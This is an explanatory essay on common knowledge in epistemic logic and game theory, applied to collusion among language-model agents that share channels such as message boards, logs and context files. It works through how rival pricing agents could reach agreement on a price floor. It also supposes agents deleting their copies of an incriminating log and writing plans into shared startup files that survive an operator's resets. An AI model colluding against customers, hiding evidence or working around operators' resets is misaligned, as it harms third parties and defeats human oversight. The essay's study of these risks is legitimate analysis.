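# Common knowledge and collusion among communicating AI agents

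## What is common knowledge, and what does it have to do with collusion?

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists used the idea to explain how people act together with nobody in command. It now also applies to AI agents, because many of them can read what the others write, and agents that can agree on a joint plan may agree on one that harms someone outside the group.

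Suppose two AI agents set prices for rival shops. Each would earn more if both charged a high price, but would lose money by charging it alone, because customers would go to the cheaper shop. Each agent has worked out from its own sales data that a joint rise would pay, but agent A doesn't know whether B has worked this out. If B hasn't, it will probably keep its price low, and A will lose money by raising its own. Even if A learns that B has worked it out, A still doesn't know whether B knows that A has. This matters because B faces the same risk and will keep its price low unless it expects A to raise its own. Each time A settles one of these questions, another like it remains. Both agents know that a joint rise would pay, but that alone doesn't give A a reason to expect B to raise its price.

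### From "everyone knows" to common knowledge

Logicians write K_i p for "agent i knows that p". *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines this kind of knowledge for networked computers without assuming they have an inner life. Agent i knows p if p is true in every situation that would have looked the same to i, so an agent cannot know something false.

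Write E p for "everyone in the group knows p", which is just K_1 p and K_2 p and so on through the members. This is mutual knowledge. Put another E in front and EE p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p. Common knowledge, C p, is the whole stack:

C p = E p and EE p and EEE p and …

The difference between everyone knowing a fact and that fact being common knowledge is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose instructor is running late. Each student may have heard the news separately and believe that she alone has heard it. Once one of them mentions it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

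An endless chain looks like more than any finite mind or machine could hold. The equivalent fixed-point form avoids the list:

C p = E (p and C p)

A statement p is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both p and that p is common knowledge. This definition is circular, and a contradiction also satisfies it because both sides of the definition are false. Logicians make the circularity harmless by taking common knowledge of p to be the greatest solution, the one that holds in the most situations. Halpern and Moses use this definition to derive a test with a finite number of steps. If everyone knows that an event has happened whenever it happens, then it is common knowledge whenever it happens. A shout in a small room passes this test, but separate letters to each person in the room fail it because the reader of one letter cannot see the others arrive.

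David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) contains the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. It requires only that people have reason to believe each link of the chain, not that they think through the links one by one. Friedell (1969), in *On the structure of shared awareness*, built an algebra of sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks …" and defined an operator for "common opinion" in it. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge of an event for two people and used the definition to prove that if they start from the same probabilities, and their later probabilities for the event are common knowledge, those later probabilities must be equal.

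### Two muddy children

A puzzle about children with mud on their foreheads is the standard demonstration that the higher levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" matter. Halpern and Moses discuss it for any number of children, but two are enough to show this.

Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads after playing. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer honestly and simultaneously. Let m be the fact that at least one child is muddy. Each child sees mud on the other, so both know m, and E m holds. EE m does not hold, because Alice doesn't know that Bob knows m. For all she can tell, her own forehead is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know m.

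If the father only asks his question, neither child ever works out the answer. Alice answers "no" because she might be clean, and Bob answers "no" for the same reason. If Alice were clean, Bob would see a clean face, have no clue about his own, and still say "no". She therefore learns nothing from his answer, however many times the father asks.

Now suppose the father begins by telling them both, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." Alice can reason as follows.

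1. Suppose I am clean.
2. Then Bob sees a clean face, and he has just heard that somebody is muddy.
3. So Bob would know at once that it is him, and would answer "yes" to the first question.
4. Bob answered "no". So I am muddy.

Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question. The table shows the four possible combinations at each stage of the story. "Ruled out" means that it is common knowledge between the children that the combination is false.

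| Alice | Bob | Before the father speaks | After his announcement | After both answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | muddy | open | open | open |
| muddy | clean | open | open | ruled out |
| clean | muddy | open | open | ruled out |
| clean | clean | open | ruled out | ruled out |

Both children can see from the start that the bottom row is false. It still stays in the table because Alice cannot rule out that she is clean, and if she were, Bob could not rule out that both of them are. The announcement removes that row, and only then does a "no" carry any information.

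With k muddy children, the chain already runs k − 1 levels high before the father speaks. His announcement supplies the rest, and the muddy children answer "yes" to the kth question. Halpern and Moses add a variation that is important for agents on a channel. If the father had told each child the same thing in private, unnoticed by the others, it would not have helped, because the children would not have seen one another hear it.

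### When a common plan is enough, and when it is not

The tables below show invented profits for the two shops from earlier, with A's profit first in each cell. We first assume that both shops have little spare stock, so a shop that undercuts its rival wins few extra sales.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A charges low** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

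If B charges high, A earns 4 by matching and 3 by undercutting. If B charges low, A earns 2 by matching and nothing by staying high. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to match what the others do and more than one way of matching is stable. "Stable" means that it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy (Nash, 1950, *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*). Here, both charging high and both charging low are Nash equilibria.

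Both agents prefer 4 to 2, but they can stay stuck at 2 even if both know this. If A thinks B will charge the high price with probability q, then charging high earns A 4q on average and charging low earns it 3q + 2(1 − q), so the high price is worth the risk only if q is at least two thirds. B faces the same calculation, so A's confidence in B has to rest on B's confidence in A, which has to rest on A's confidence in B, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the same regress with a couple who have lost each other in a four-floor department store, a problem that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous. Common knowledge of which floor both are heading for would solve the couple's problem, and common knowledge of a plan such as "both high from Monday" would solve the shops'. Once each agent is sure that the other will follow the plan, neither has any reason to deviate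 from it.

If a shop that undercuts instead has enough stock to serve every customer, undercutting a high-priced rival earns 5 rather than 3, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A charges low** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by charging low (5 rather than 4 if B charges high, 2 rather than 0 if B charges low), and the same is true for B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge low, although both would prefer that both charge high. Announcing "both high from Monday" to the two agents doesn't solve this problem, because the surer A is that B will charge high, the surer it is of earning 5 by charging low. The announcement makes it common knowledge that somebody proposed a plan. But the agents can't have common knowledge that both will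 follow the plan while each does better by breaking it, because then it is false that both will follow it, and nobody can know something false.

Knowing more about one another may even prevent agents from cooperating. In an example from David Hume, two neighbouring farmers need each other's help at harvest, and their corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop realises that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have nothing more to gain from her and will not return the favour. She therefore does not help him, he does not help her, and corn rots in both fields. She refuses because she knows that he understands the situation and will act in his own interest.

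This changes in a repeated game, where the same parties play round after round and each can respond to what the others did before. A can threaten to drop its price if B undercuts, and a high price may become stable if the agents care enough about the future. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient language-model agents settle above the competitive price, while short-sighted ones do not. However, low prices remain stable too, so the agents again have more than one stable way to behave and need to settle on the same one. Common knowledge of a plan can help a cartel do this.

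### Collusion, agents and channels

Coordination is usually harmless. Two warehouse robots that agree on who takes which aisle are doing what their owner wants. Collusion is joint conduct that benefits the participants at the expense of a third party or against the purpose they were deployed for. With the shops, the third party is the customer. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) also requires harm to a third party when it classifies messages between competing agents as explicit collusion. A message counts only if it is aimed at retail terms, such as a price floor, and would harm customers or excluded competitors. An offer to pool orders from a supplier counts as neutral.

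Explicit collusion works through messages that propose, accept or police a joint plan. In tacit collusion the parties exchange no proposals and sustain the arrangement by watching and answering one another's conduct. As a case without messages, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations: after stations took up pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers, though the algorithms had no explicit channel between them. (They were not language models.)

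Researchers draw the line between tacit and explicit collusion in different places. *Emergent Misaligned Communication* classifies coded hints about retail prices as tacit collusion. But a hint that its reader takes as a proposal has the same effect as an open offer, so it belongs with explicit collusion. Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) looks for overt or tacit coordination and for prices above the competitive level, and its evaluator reads the sellers' written reasoning to find the coordination. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by the agents' strategies, meaning how each would react to the other, so two high prices make a cartel only if undercutting would draw a response that makes it unprofitable. That seems right for tacit collusion, where high prices could have several causes.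 But when agents have written out a plan, the messages alone are evidence of an attempt, whatever happens to prices later.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending messages or setting prices, over many steps. A shared channel is any place where several such agents can read what the others write, such as a group chat, a wiki, a common log, or a message board like those that OpenAI's agents used in 2026. Some channels are just storage, such as the shared state described in *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small models. Every agent can read and write this state. *EffGen* contrasts it with messages that each have a named sender and receiver. With a shared state, an agent can inform all the others without addressing any of them.

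### Publicity, truthfulness and reasoning

The father's announcement worked because it was public and true, and because the children could reason about each other. Messages between AI agents may not meet all three conditions.

A message is public when everyone sees everyone else receive it. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors share one memory, and all their knowledge depends on its contents, then mutual and common knowledge are the same. *DICE* (2026), a mathematical model of coordinating language-model agents, similarly assumes that whatever enters the public stream becomes common knowledge, while each agent's notes and retrieved documents stay private. Actual agents may not know whether the place they are writing in is public. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studies agents that share a memory but are not told that it is shared. Such an agent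 can read a note, and even act on it, without knowing that the others are reading it too, so the note's contents are mutual knowledge at most.

It was easy to assume that the father was telling the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* calls this assumption crucial to the puzzle, because without it the announcement produces only common belief. Lewis came to regret the word "knowledge" for a related reason, since what people held in common in his sense could be false. Truthfulness is much harder to assume between rival sellers, because in the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that intends to undercut has an incentive to announce a high price first.

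The assumption about reasoning is easier to miss because the formal definition builds it in. Under Halpern and Moses's definition, an agent knows everything that follows from what it has seen, even if it never works it out. For her proof, Alice has to actually draw the inference and be sure that Bob would have drawn his, because she can't learn anything about her forehead from his "no" if he wasn't following. Lewis therefore required that people share standards of reasoning and know that they do. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) makes a related point with two agents who start with the values 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. Even when both starting values are common knowledge, the value the first agent chooses becomes common knowledge only if her strategy, the rule by which she chooses, is already common knowledge.

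Agents that write to each other in ordinary language must also interpret the words the same way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that messages between such agents can drift in meaning over several rounds with no obvious error at any step. Two agents could then each be certain they had agreed on a price rise while having different prices in mind.

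## When does a message on a shared channel become common knowledge?

An agent that proposes a plan often cannot tell whether its message has arrived. That doubt alone can prevent common knowledge, even when the message does arrive. A message becomes common knowledge only if all its readers learn at the same moment that they all have it. Few channels make this possible, but many give agents something weaker that is enough for some joint plans.

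### The coordinated attack

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The crossing normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost or be captured. The computer scientist Jim Gray described this problem in 1978, and Halpern and Moses used it to connect messages with knowledge. Nobody lies or forges an order, so the only danger is that a message goes missing.

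General A sends a messenger to General B proposing an attack at dawn, and the messenger arrives. B now knows the proposal, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A can't tell whether that message arrived. Each delivered message adds one level to the chain of "knows that" and leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

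Suppose each general follows a fixed rule for what to do, given the time and the messages he has received. Suppose also that the rules never lead one general to attack alone, and that neither attacks if no message arrives. Induction on the number of messages that arrive then shows that the generals never attack.

1. If no message arrives, nobody attacks, by assumption.
2. Suppose that nobody attacks on any night when k messages arrive, and take a night when k + 1 arrive.
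3. The sender of the last message to arrive hears nothing afterwards. For him, the night looks just as it would have looked if that messenger and all later ones had disappeared on the way.
4. On that other night only k messages arrive, so he does not attack. He cannot tell the two nights apart, so he does not attack on the actual night either.
5. The rules never lead one general to attack alone, so the other general does not attack.

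The result therefore carries over from no messages to one, from one to two, and so on. The generals stay in camp even if every messenger gets through. Whether they attack cannot depend on the last messenger's arrival, because the general who sent him would have to attack without knowing that he had arrived.

Halpern and Moses also show why no finite number of levels of knowledge would be enough. If some pair of rules permitted an attack, then whenever both generals attacked, each would know that both were attacking. The attack would then be common knowledge whenever it happened. A guaranteed joint attack therefore requires common knowledge of the attack, whereas k muddy children needed only k levels.

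The generals fail to coordinate mainly because they demand certainty. Relaxing the timing doesn't help, because Halpern and Moses prove that no rules can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too. Simple rules work, however, if messengers are reliable enough and each general accepts a high probability that the other attacks. Game theorists use the electronic mail game and common p-belief to study what happens just short of certainty.

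### Uncertain arrival and uncertain timing

Halpern and Moses extend the result from generals to any group of communicating processors. They call communication "not guaranteed" when two conditions hold. First, from any moment on, it is possible that no further message will arrive. Second, when a processor has received nothing for a while, then for all it knows, no other processor has received anything in that time either.

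Halpern and Moses prove that if two histories on such a channel have the same starting conditions and the same clock readings, but messages arrive in only one of them, the same facts are common knowledge in both at any given time. Some facts can still become common knowledge without messages. For example, if all the processors share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messages have arrived.

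The same holds if every message is sure to arrive but may take any length of time. Even a small, bounded uncertainty about timing is enough, as they show with two processors, R2 and D2. Suppose R2 sends D2 a message that does not include the time. Both processors know that it will arrive either at once or exactly one minute later.

If R2 sends the message at 12:00, it can't be sure before 12:01 that D2 has it. D2 doesn't know when R2 sent the message, and it may have arrived instantly, so D2 must wait a minute after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. But D2 may have received it only at 12:01 and be waiting until 12:02, so R2 has to wait until then too. Each round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes one minute. By 13:00 they have completed sixty rounds, and they still lack common knowledge that R2 sent the message.

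A delay doesn't by itself prevent common knowledge. If a message sent at 12:00 always took exactly one minute to arrive, and this was common knowledge between the two processors, the sending would become common knowledge at 12:01. A shared clock also solves the problem if R2 writes the sending time into the message, because at 12:01 both processors can be certain that the latest possible arrival time has passed.

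These repairs work because they let both processors reach common knowledge at the same moment. If p is common knowledge, every agent knows that it is. Suppose p becomes common knowledge at noon, but B's record of what it has seen doesn't change at noon. B's knowledge depends only on that record, so B must already have known just before noon that p was common knowledge. Since nobody can know something false, p was common knowledge before noon, which contradicts the assumption. Every agent's record therefore has to change at the instant p becomes common knowledge.

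Halpern and Moses conclude that common knowledge of new facts is, strictly speaking, unattainable in practical distributed systems, because real machines can't guarantee that everyone receives a message at the same moment. People can't attain it either, since the children in the muddy children puzzle may each take in their father's words at a slightly different moment.

The theorems rule out less coordination than they seem to. Halpern and Moses consider it safe for processors to act as if a fact were common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict this. The solution to the puzzle still works if no child ever discovers that another understood the father a moment later. But acting too soon can cause errors. The sites of a distributed database commit a transaction at slightly different times, and their records may disagree in between. Later theorists have also revised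 the concept. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) uses a notion of common knowledge that applies in changing situations where the traditional kind does not arise.

### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Halpern and Moses define three substitutes for common knowledge that practical systems can often attain. Each keeps the circular form of the definition, C p = E (p and C p), but replaces E, "everyone knows", with a weaker condition.

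For common knowledge within a time window, E becomes "everyone comes to know within the same interval of length ε". A broadcast channel provides this if every message reaches everyone and its first and last arrivals are never more than ε apart. The total delay doesn't matter, so a channel that takes a day to deliver but reaches everyone within the same second gives a window of one second. If delivery times have no upper limit, messages cannot create this kind of common knowledge, however long the window.

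A time window supports actions that must happen close together, as price rises often must. If the invented profits of the two shops with little spare stock are hourly, a shop that raises its price ten minutes before its rival earns nothing in those ten minutes instead of a third of a unit. Once both prices are high, it earns 4 an hour instead of 2 and makes up the loss in another ten minutes. The shops therefore need exact simultaneity much less than the generals do.

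Eventual common knowledge replaces E with "everyone knows at some time or other". A broadcast that is sure to reach everyone creates it, even with no limit on the delay. It supports plans in which everyone eventually acts and the order doesn't matter. For example, ten agents could use it to coordinate deleting their own copies of an incriminating log. A shop that wants to raise its price could not rely on it, because the shop might lose customers for months before its competitor raised its price too. Messages that might never arrive cannot create even this kind of common knowledge.

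With timestamped common knowledge, E becomes "everyone knows at time T on their own clock". It supports plans with an appointed time, such as "both high from Monday at nine". Halpern and Moses show that its strength depends on the clocks. If all clocks agree, it amounts to ordinary common knowledge at time T. If they differ by at most ε, it gives common knowledge within a window of ε. If they are only guaranteed to reach T at some point, it gives eventual common knowledge. In a system that works in phases, the phase number can serve as the timestamp, even if the phases do not end at the same instant everywhere.

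### How can one event be enough?

Each acknowledgement adds only one level to the chain of "I know that you know". When someone makes an announcement in a room, the people there seem to get every level at once. David Lewis explained this with what he called a basis for common knowledge, a state of affairs from which everyone can infer something about the world and also that the others can make the same inferences.

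Suppose an operator reads out a new delivery date at a meeting with Ann and Ben. Call the announcement S and the new date p. In the account of Lewis's theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, S is a basis for common knowledge of p under these conditions:

- Ann and Ben each have reason to believe that S happened.
- S gives each of them reason to believe that the other has reason to believe that S happened.
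- S gives each of them reason to believe p.
- Each has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from S.

Ann has reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe S. She also has reason to believe that he would infer p from S, as she does. She therefore has reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe p. Ben can make the same inference about Ann, and Ann has reason to believe that he can. The four conditions are enough to continue this reasoning for any number of levels.

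In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, Clark and Marshall look for the situations in which people have such a basis. In Halpern and Moses's summary, people can have it through membership of a community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means, or through co-presence, which means being together when something happens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise distinguishes people who have experienced certain events together from people who merely belong to the same culture.

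For computers, the counterpart of community membership is information that every processor has from the start. Standing instructions shared by language-model agents are an example, provided the agents know that they all have the same instructions. Co-presence is harder to reproduce, and Halpern and Moses warn that it is not obvious how to do so by passing messages.

In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* describes two rules of thumb that people use to judge what they share. They assume that they share what they can both perceive when they are together and attending to the same thing, and what has already come up in the conversation. These assumptions can be wrong, and people keep adjusting them. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares the process to a piano duet, in which the players have to update what they share from moment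 to moment. Agents have much less opportunity to make these adjustments on a message board. An agent that treats everything on the board as shared will be wrong about any agent that hasn't opened it.

Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) applies the idea of common knowledge to public ceremonies, which help people act together because everyone present can see that the others are watching. His earlier network models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, show that private links can sometimes achieve the same thing. In one example, four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three people take part, themselves included. Each knows the willingness of their direct contacts but not of anyone else.

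In the first arrangement, the four form a square, so person 1 is in contact with 2 and 4 but not with 3. Person 1 can't rule out that 3 would never revolt. In that case person 2 would have to rely on 4, whom 2 knows nothing about, and would stay at home. Person 1 therefore can't count on 2 and stays at home as well. The others reason in the same way, so nobody revolts, although each of them knows that three people are willing.

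If the same number of links instead connects 1, 2 and 3 to one another and 4 only to 3, the three in the triangle have common knowledge that they are all willing, and they can revolt. They need no public announcement, because the pattern of links is common knowledge. A small group of agents that can all write to one another might therefore be able to coordinate when a larger ring of agents cannot. Real agents have a harder task than Chwe's rebels, though, because they have to send messages that might go astray, while the model gives each person correct knowledge of their contacts.

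Some philosophers doubt that even public events produce common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument by Harvey Lederman in which Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Alice can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it does, Bob can't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to Alice. After 200 such steps the height reaches 100 cm, so Alice and Bob don't even have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. In reply, Daniel Immerman argues that people often know there are gaps in the range of possible values, and that the steps can't continue past a gap.

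Digital text is made of discrete characters, so two agents that receive the same message do not perceive its characters slightly differently, as two people might perceive the height of a mast. Lederman's argument therefore seems weaker for the wording of a message than for a mast, though it may still apply to the meaning of a vague phrase such as "a reasonable price". *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts some of the arguments against common knowledge among ordinary people and reserves the concept for ideally rational ones. It adds that theories about such ideal people do not predict how ordinary people behave. The same caution seems right for language-model agents, whose reasoning is far from ideal. Experiments are needed to find out what these agents do with a channel, because the theory can show only what the channel makes possible.

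### Comparing channels

The table applies these conditions to four common arrangements. It assumes that agents understand the messages and know how their own channel works.

| Channel | Who sees the message? | Who knows who saw it? | Is reading visible? | What can the group reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text placed in every agent's context at the start of a round | Every agent in that round | Everyone | It need not be, since nobody acts without the text | Common knowledge timestamped by round |
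| Group chat | Current members, when they next run | Everyone knows who should see it | Only through replies or read receipts | Common knowledge within a time window if all are sure to read promptly, eventual if they are sure to read at some point |
| Append-only log, read at will | Whoever opens it | Nobody, unless it records visits | Usually not | Mutual knowledge if everyone happens to read it |
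| Pairwise mail | The addressee | The sender, after a reply | Only through a reply | One more level per reply, within the pair |

An agent's context is the text its language model receives each time it runs. Putting a message in every agent's context comes closest to the father's announcement, because every agent has the message before it can act. But the agents must also know that the others receive it. Otherwise, the message has no more effect than the father's words would have had in private.

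A log may contain the same message as the shared memory of Halpern and Moses without making it common knowledge, because an agent that opens the log only when it chooses to may not know what the log now contains.

### Contexts that change

Halpern and Moses distinguish between processors whose knowledge depends on their complete history and processors whose knowledge depends only on their current state. The first kind never forgets that it once knew something, but the second kind can, because two different pasts may lead to the same state. A language-model agent that receives its full transcript each time it runs resembles a processor with a complete history. Many agents receive only part of their transcript, so they can forget that they once knew something.

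Suppose A proposes a plan, and software later cuts that message from B's context to save space. B can no longer tell whether anyone proposed the plan, so the proposal is no longer common knowledge in the group, even if every other agent can still read it. Common knowledge also fails if B still has the message but A cannot rule out that B has lost it, because A then doesn't know that B knows about the proposal.

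Summaries have a similar effect. Suppose A's summary of a long discussion keeps the sentence "nobody sells below 50", while B's keeps only "the agents discussed prices". Each summary may be accurate, but the agents no longer share the price floor. Even if both summaries keep it, neither agent knows what the other's contains. If the system instead writes a single summary and places it in every context, that summary works as a new public announcement. The agents can then have common knowledge of what it contains, but not of details it leaves out.

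If nine agents have common knowledge of a plan and a tenth starts later, having never heard of it, the plan is not common knowledge among all ten. The newcomer can learn about the plan from the old messages, but the nine won't know that it has unless they see it receive them or know that every newcomer receives the history.

A reset returns an agent to its starting instructions and removes everything it has learned since. If resets can happen without notice, the other agents can never be sure that it still remembers a plan made in conversation. They can be sure of what is in its starting instructions, so a plan is much more durable if it is written in a file that every agent loads at the start. If all the agents can write to such a file, clearing their contexts is of limited use to an operator who wants to prevent lasting agreements between them.

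### Ten agents and one board

Suppose ten agents share a message board and cannot see when anyone else reads it. At 9:00 agent 1 posts "From noon, nobody sells below 50". The other nine read the post at different times, the last at 9:52. At 10:00 the post is mutual knowledge, because all ten know what it says. But no agent knows that all ten know, because agent 1 doesn't know whether anyone has read the post, and each of the others knows only that it and agent 1 know what it says.

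If each reader adds a note that says "read", the agent that arrives at 9:52 finds eight notes from the other readers, so it knows that everyone has now seen the post. The other nine agents left the board before this last agent wrote its note, so they won't see that note until they return.

Suppose all ten agents return between 10:00 and 11:00, and each writes that it has seen the full set of notes. By 11:00 everyone knows that everyone knows about the post. Another round before noon adds a third level of knowledge, and each later round adds one more. After each round, the agents that wrote the latest notes still don't know whether everyone has read them. The notes also don't show that any agent intends to keep to the price.

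A known schedule works better than any number of acknowledgements. Suppose it is common knowledge that every agent opens the board at least once an hour and keeps what it reads, and that all their clocks agree. If a post is stamped 9:00, then at 10:00 every agent knows that all the others have read it and that they can all work this out. The post is then common knowledge without any acknowledgements.

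If the clocks may differ by up to two minutes, each agent can wait until 10:02 on its own clock. The post is then timestamped common knowledge, and if each agent changes its price at noon on its own clock, all the changes will happen within two minutes of one another. But if any agent might miss its hourly visit, the schedule no longer guarantees that everyone has read the post, and the ten agents face the same problem as the generals.

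## How close to common knowledge is close enough to act?

If one of the ten agents might miss its hourly visit to the board, the group can't have common knowledge of the post, though every agent may think it very likely that the others have read it. Whether that is enough for a joint price rise depends on how much each agent gains if they all raise prices, and how much it loses if it raises its price and another doesn't. It also depends on what the agents think likely, since two agents can be certain of a thousand levels of "A knows that B knows" and still have good reason to keep their prices low.

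### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) changes the coordinated attack problem so that the players weigh a gain against a loss instead of demanding certainty. They face one of two games, and only one player learns which. The version below uses the two shops and slightly simpler payoffs than Rubinstein's.

On a busy day, each shop gains M if both raise their prices, and a shop that raises its price alone loses L. On a quiet day, a shop that raises its price loses L whatever the other does. A shop that keeps its price low neither gains nor loses anything. Half of all days are busy, and only agent A can see which kind of day it is.

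If the day is busy, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's computer. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability ε, and the exchange stops as soon as one is lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and sets its price.

When the exchange stops, neither agent can tell which message went missing. Suppose A's computer has sent its third message and received no reply. Either that message went missing, which has probability ε, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that A's own message went missing is therefore

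ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε)

A knows that a message went missing because the exchange has stopped, but it could be either A's last message or B's confirmation of it. A's message is slightly more likely to be the missing one, because B's confirmation could only go missing if A's message had arrived. If each message is lost with probability ε = 0.1, the probability that A's message was the one lost is 0.526. More reliable messages hardly change this, and with ε = 0.001 the probability is still just over one half.

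Rubinstein assumes that L is greater than M. The agents can then reason as follows, with ε = 0.1.

1. On a quiet day, A keeps its price low, because raising it would certainly lose money.
2. If B has received nothing, either the day is quiet or A's first message went missing. The probability that the day is quiet is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91, so B keeps its price low.
3. If A has sent one message and heard nothing, the probability that B has received nothing is 0.526. In that case B keeps its price low, by step 2. Even if B would raise its price in the other case, A can expect at most 0.474M − 0.526L from raising its own. This is negative, so A keeps its price low.
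4. If B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing, the probability that A never got it is 0.526. In that case A has sent only one message and keeps its price low, by step 3. B faces the same sum as A did and keeps its price low too.

The same reasoning then applies to A after two messages, to B after two, and so on for any number of messages. With ε = 0.001, the computers send an average of a thousand messages on a busy day, but neither agent ever raises its price.

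The reasoning in step 3 works only if L is greater than (1 − ε)M, because otherwise A's best possible expectation isn't negative. If L is smaller than that, joint action can be an equilibrium. Take M = 10, L = 5 and ε = 0.1, and let both agents follow the rule "raise the price if you know that the day is busy". After one unanswered message, A expects 0.474 × 10 − 0.526 × 5, a gain of 2.1, so it raises its price. An agent that has received any message is certain that the other knows the day is busy, so it raises its price too. If B has received nothing, it expects a loss from raising its price and keeps it low. Neither agent can do better by breaking the rule. On one busy day in ten, A's first message is lost and A raises its price alone, but over all busy days A still gains 8.5 on average. Keeping prices low every day is also an equilibrium, so the agents need some reason to expect the better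 one.

Confirmations can prevent coordination that a single message would allow. Suppose M = 10, L = 90 and ε = 0.01, and A's computer sends one message that B's computer never confirms. A assigns probability 0.99 to its arrival, so A's expected gain from raising its price is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9. If B receives the message, it knows that A will raise its price, so joint action is an equilibrium. With endless automatic confirmations, however, if A's first message goes unanswered, A thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message was lost, and refuses to act. That gives B reason to refuse when it has received only one message, and the same reasoning extends to any number of messages. A fixed limit of one message and one confirmation would work, because B would expect no answer to its confirmation and so wouldn't take silence as a sign that it was lost.

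Later papers varied the set-up. According to *Faulty Communication*, the unravelling still occurs when the timing is more realistic. It also occurs in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator so that both players have the same kind of information. The players can then act together if the rate of message failure is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

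### Common p-belief

The agents in Rubinstein's game lack a different kind of approximation to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replace "knows" at every level with "believes with probability at least p". An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end.

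Common p-belief, like common knowledge, can be tested without checking an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. Something is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the thing in question with probability at least p. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, lecture notes on Monderer and Samet's paper, Oyama (2015) proves that this test is equivalent to the endless list.

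In the electronic mail game, no number of messages makes it common p-belief that the day is busy, for any p of one half or more. If B has received nothing, it thinks the day is probably quiet. If A has sent one message and received no reply, it thinks B has probably received nothing, and the same doubt recurs at each higher level, as before. Even agents with a thousand levels of certain knowledge don't have a fairly weak belief at every level.

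The levels of belief must also be likely to hold all at once. Someone who gives each of twenty statements a probability of 0.95 may give a much lower probability to all twenty being true. For any p between one half and 1, *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* constructs events for which each chain of "A believes that B believes", taken separately, almost always holds when "believes" means "gives a probability of at least p". Yet these events are never common belief at any probability above one half.

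The payoffs determine how large p has to be. If an agent thinks that the others will act with probability q, it expects qM − (1 − q)L from joining them. This is at least zero when

q ≥ L / (L + M)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, the threshold is 5/15, or one third. If the loss is 90 instead, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. Each of the two shops with little spare stock gains 1 by matching a high price (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 by charging it alone (0 instead of 2), which gives the two thirds found earlier. The bound in the electronic mail game follows from the same formula. After one unanswered message, A assigns probability (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) to the message having arrived, which is at least L/(L + M) exactly when L is at most (1 − ε)M.

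Oyama proves that when agents choose only between acting and not acting, they can act in equilibrium exactly where the opportunity is common p-belief at this threshold. The proof holds for any number of agents, even if their thresholds differ. It shows that an equilibrium with joint action exists, but not that the agents will choose it over the one in which nobody acts.

### The board again

Suppose agent 1 posts a plan on the board, and the plan works only if all ten agents join. Each agent, including agent 1 for simplicity, has a 0.95 probability of reading the post in time, independently of the others, and every agent that reads it joins. An agent that has read the post assigns a probability of 0.95^9, or about 0.63, to all nine others having read it.

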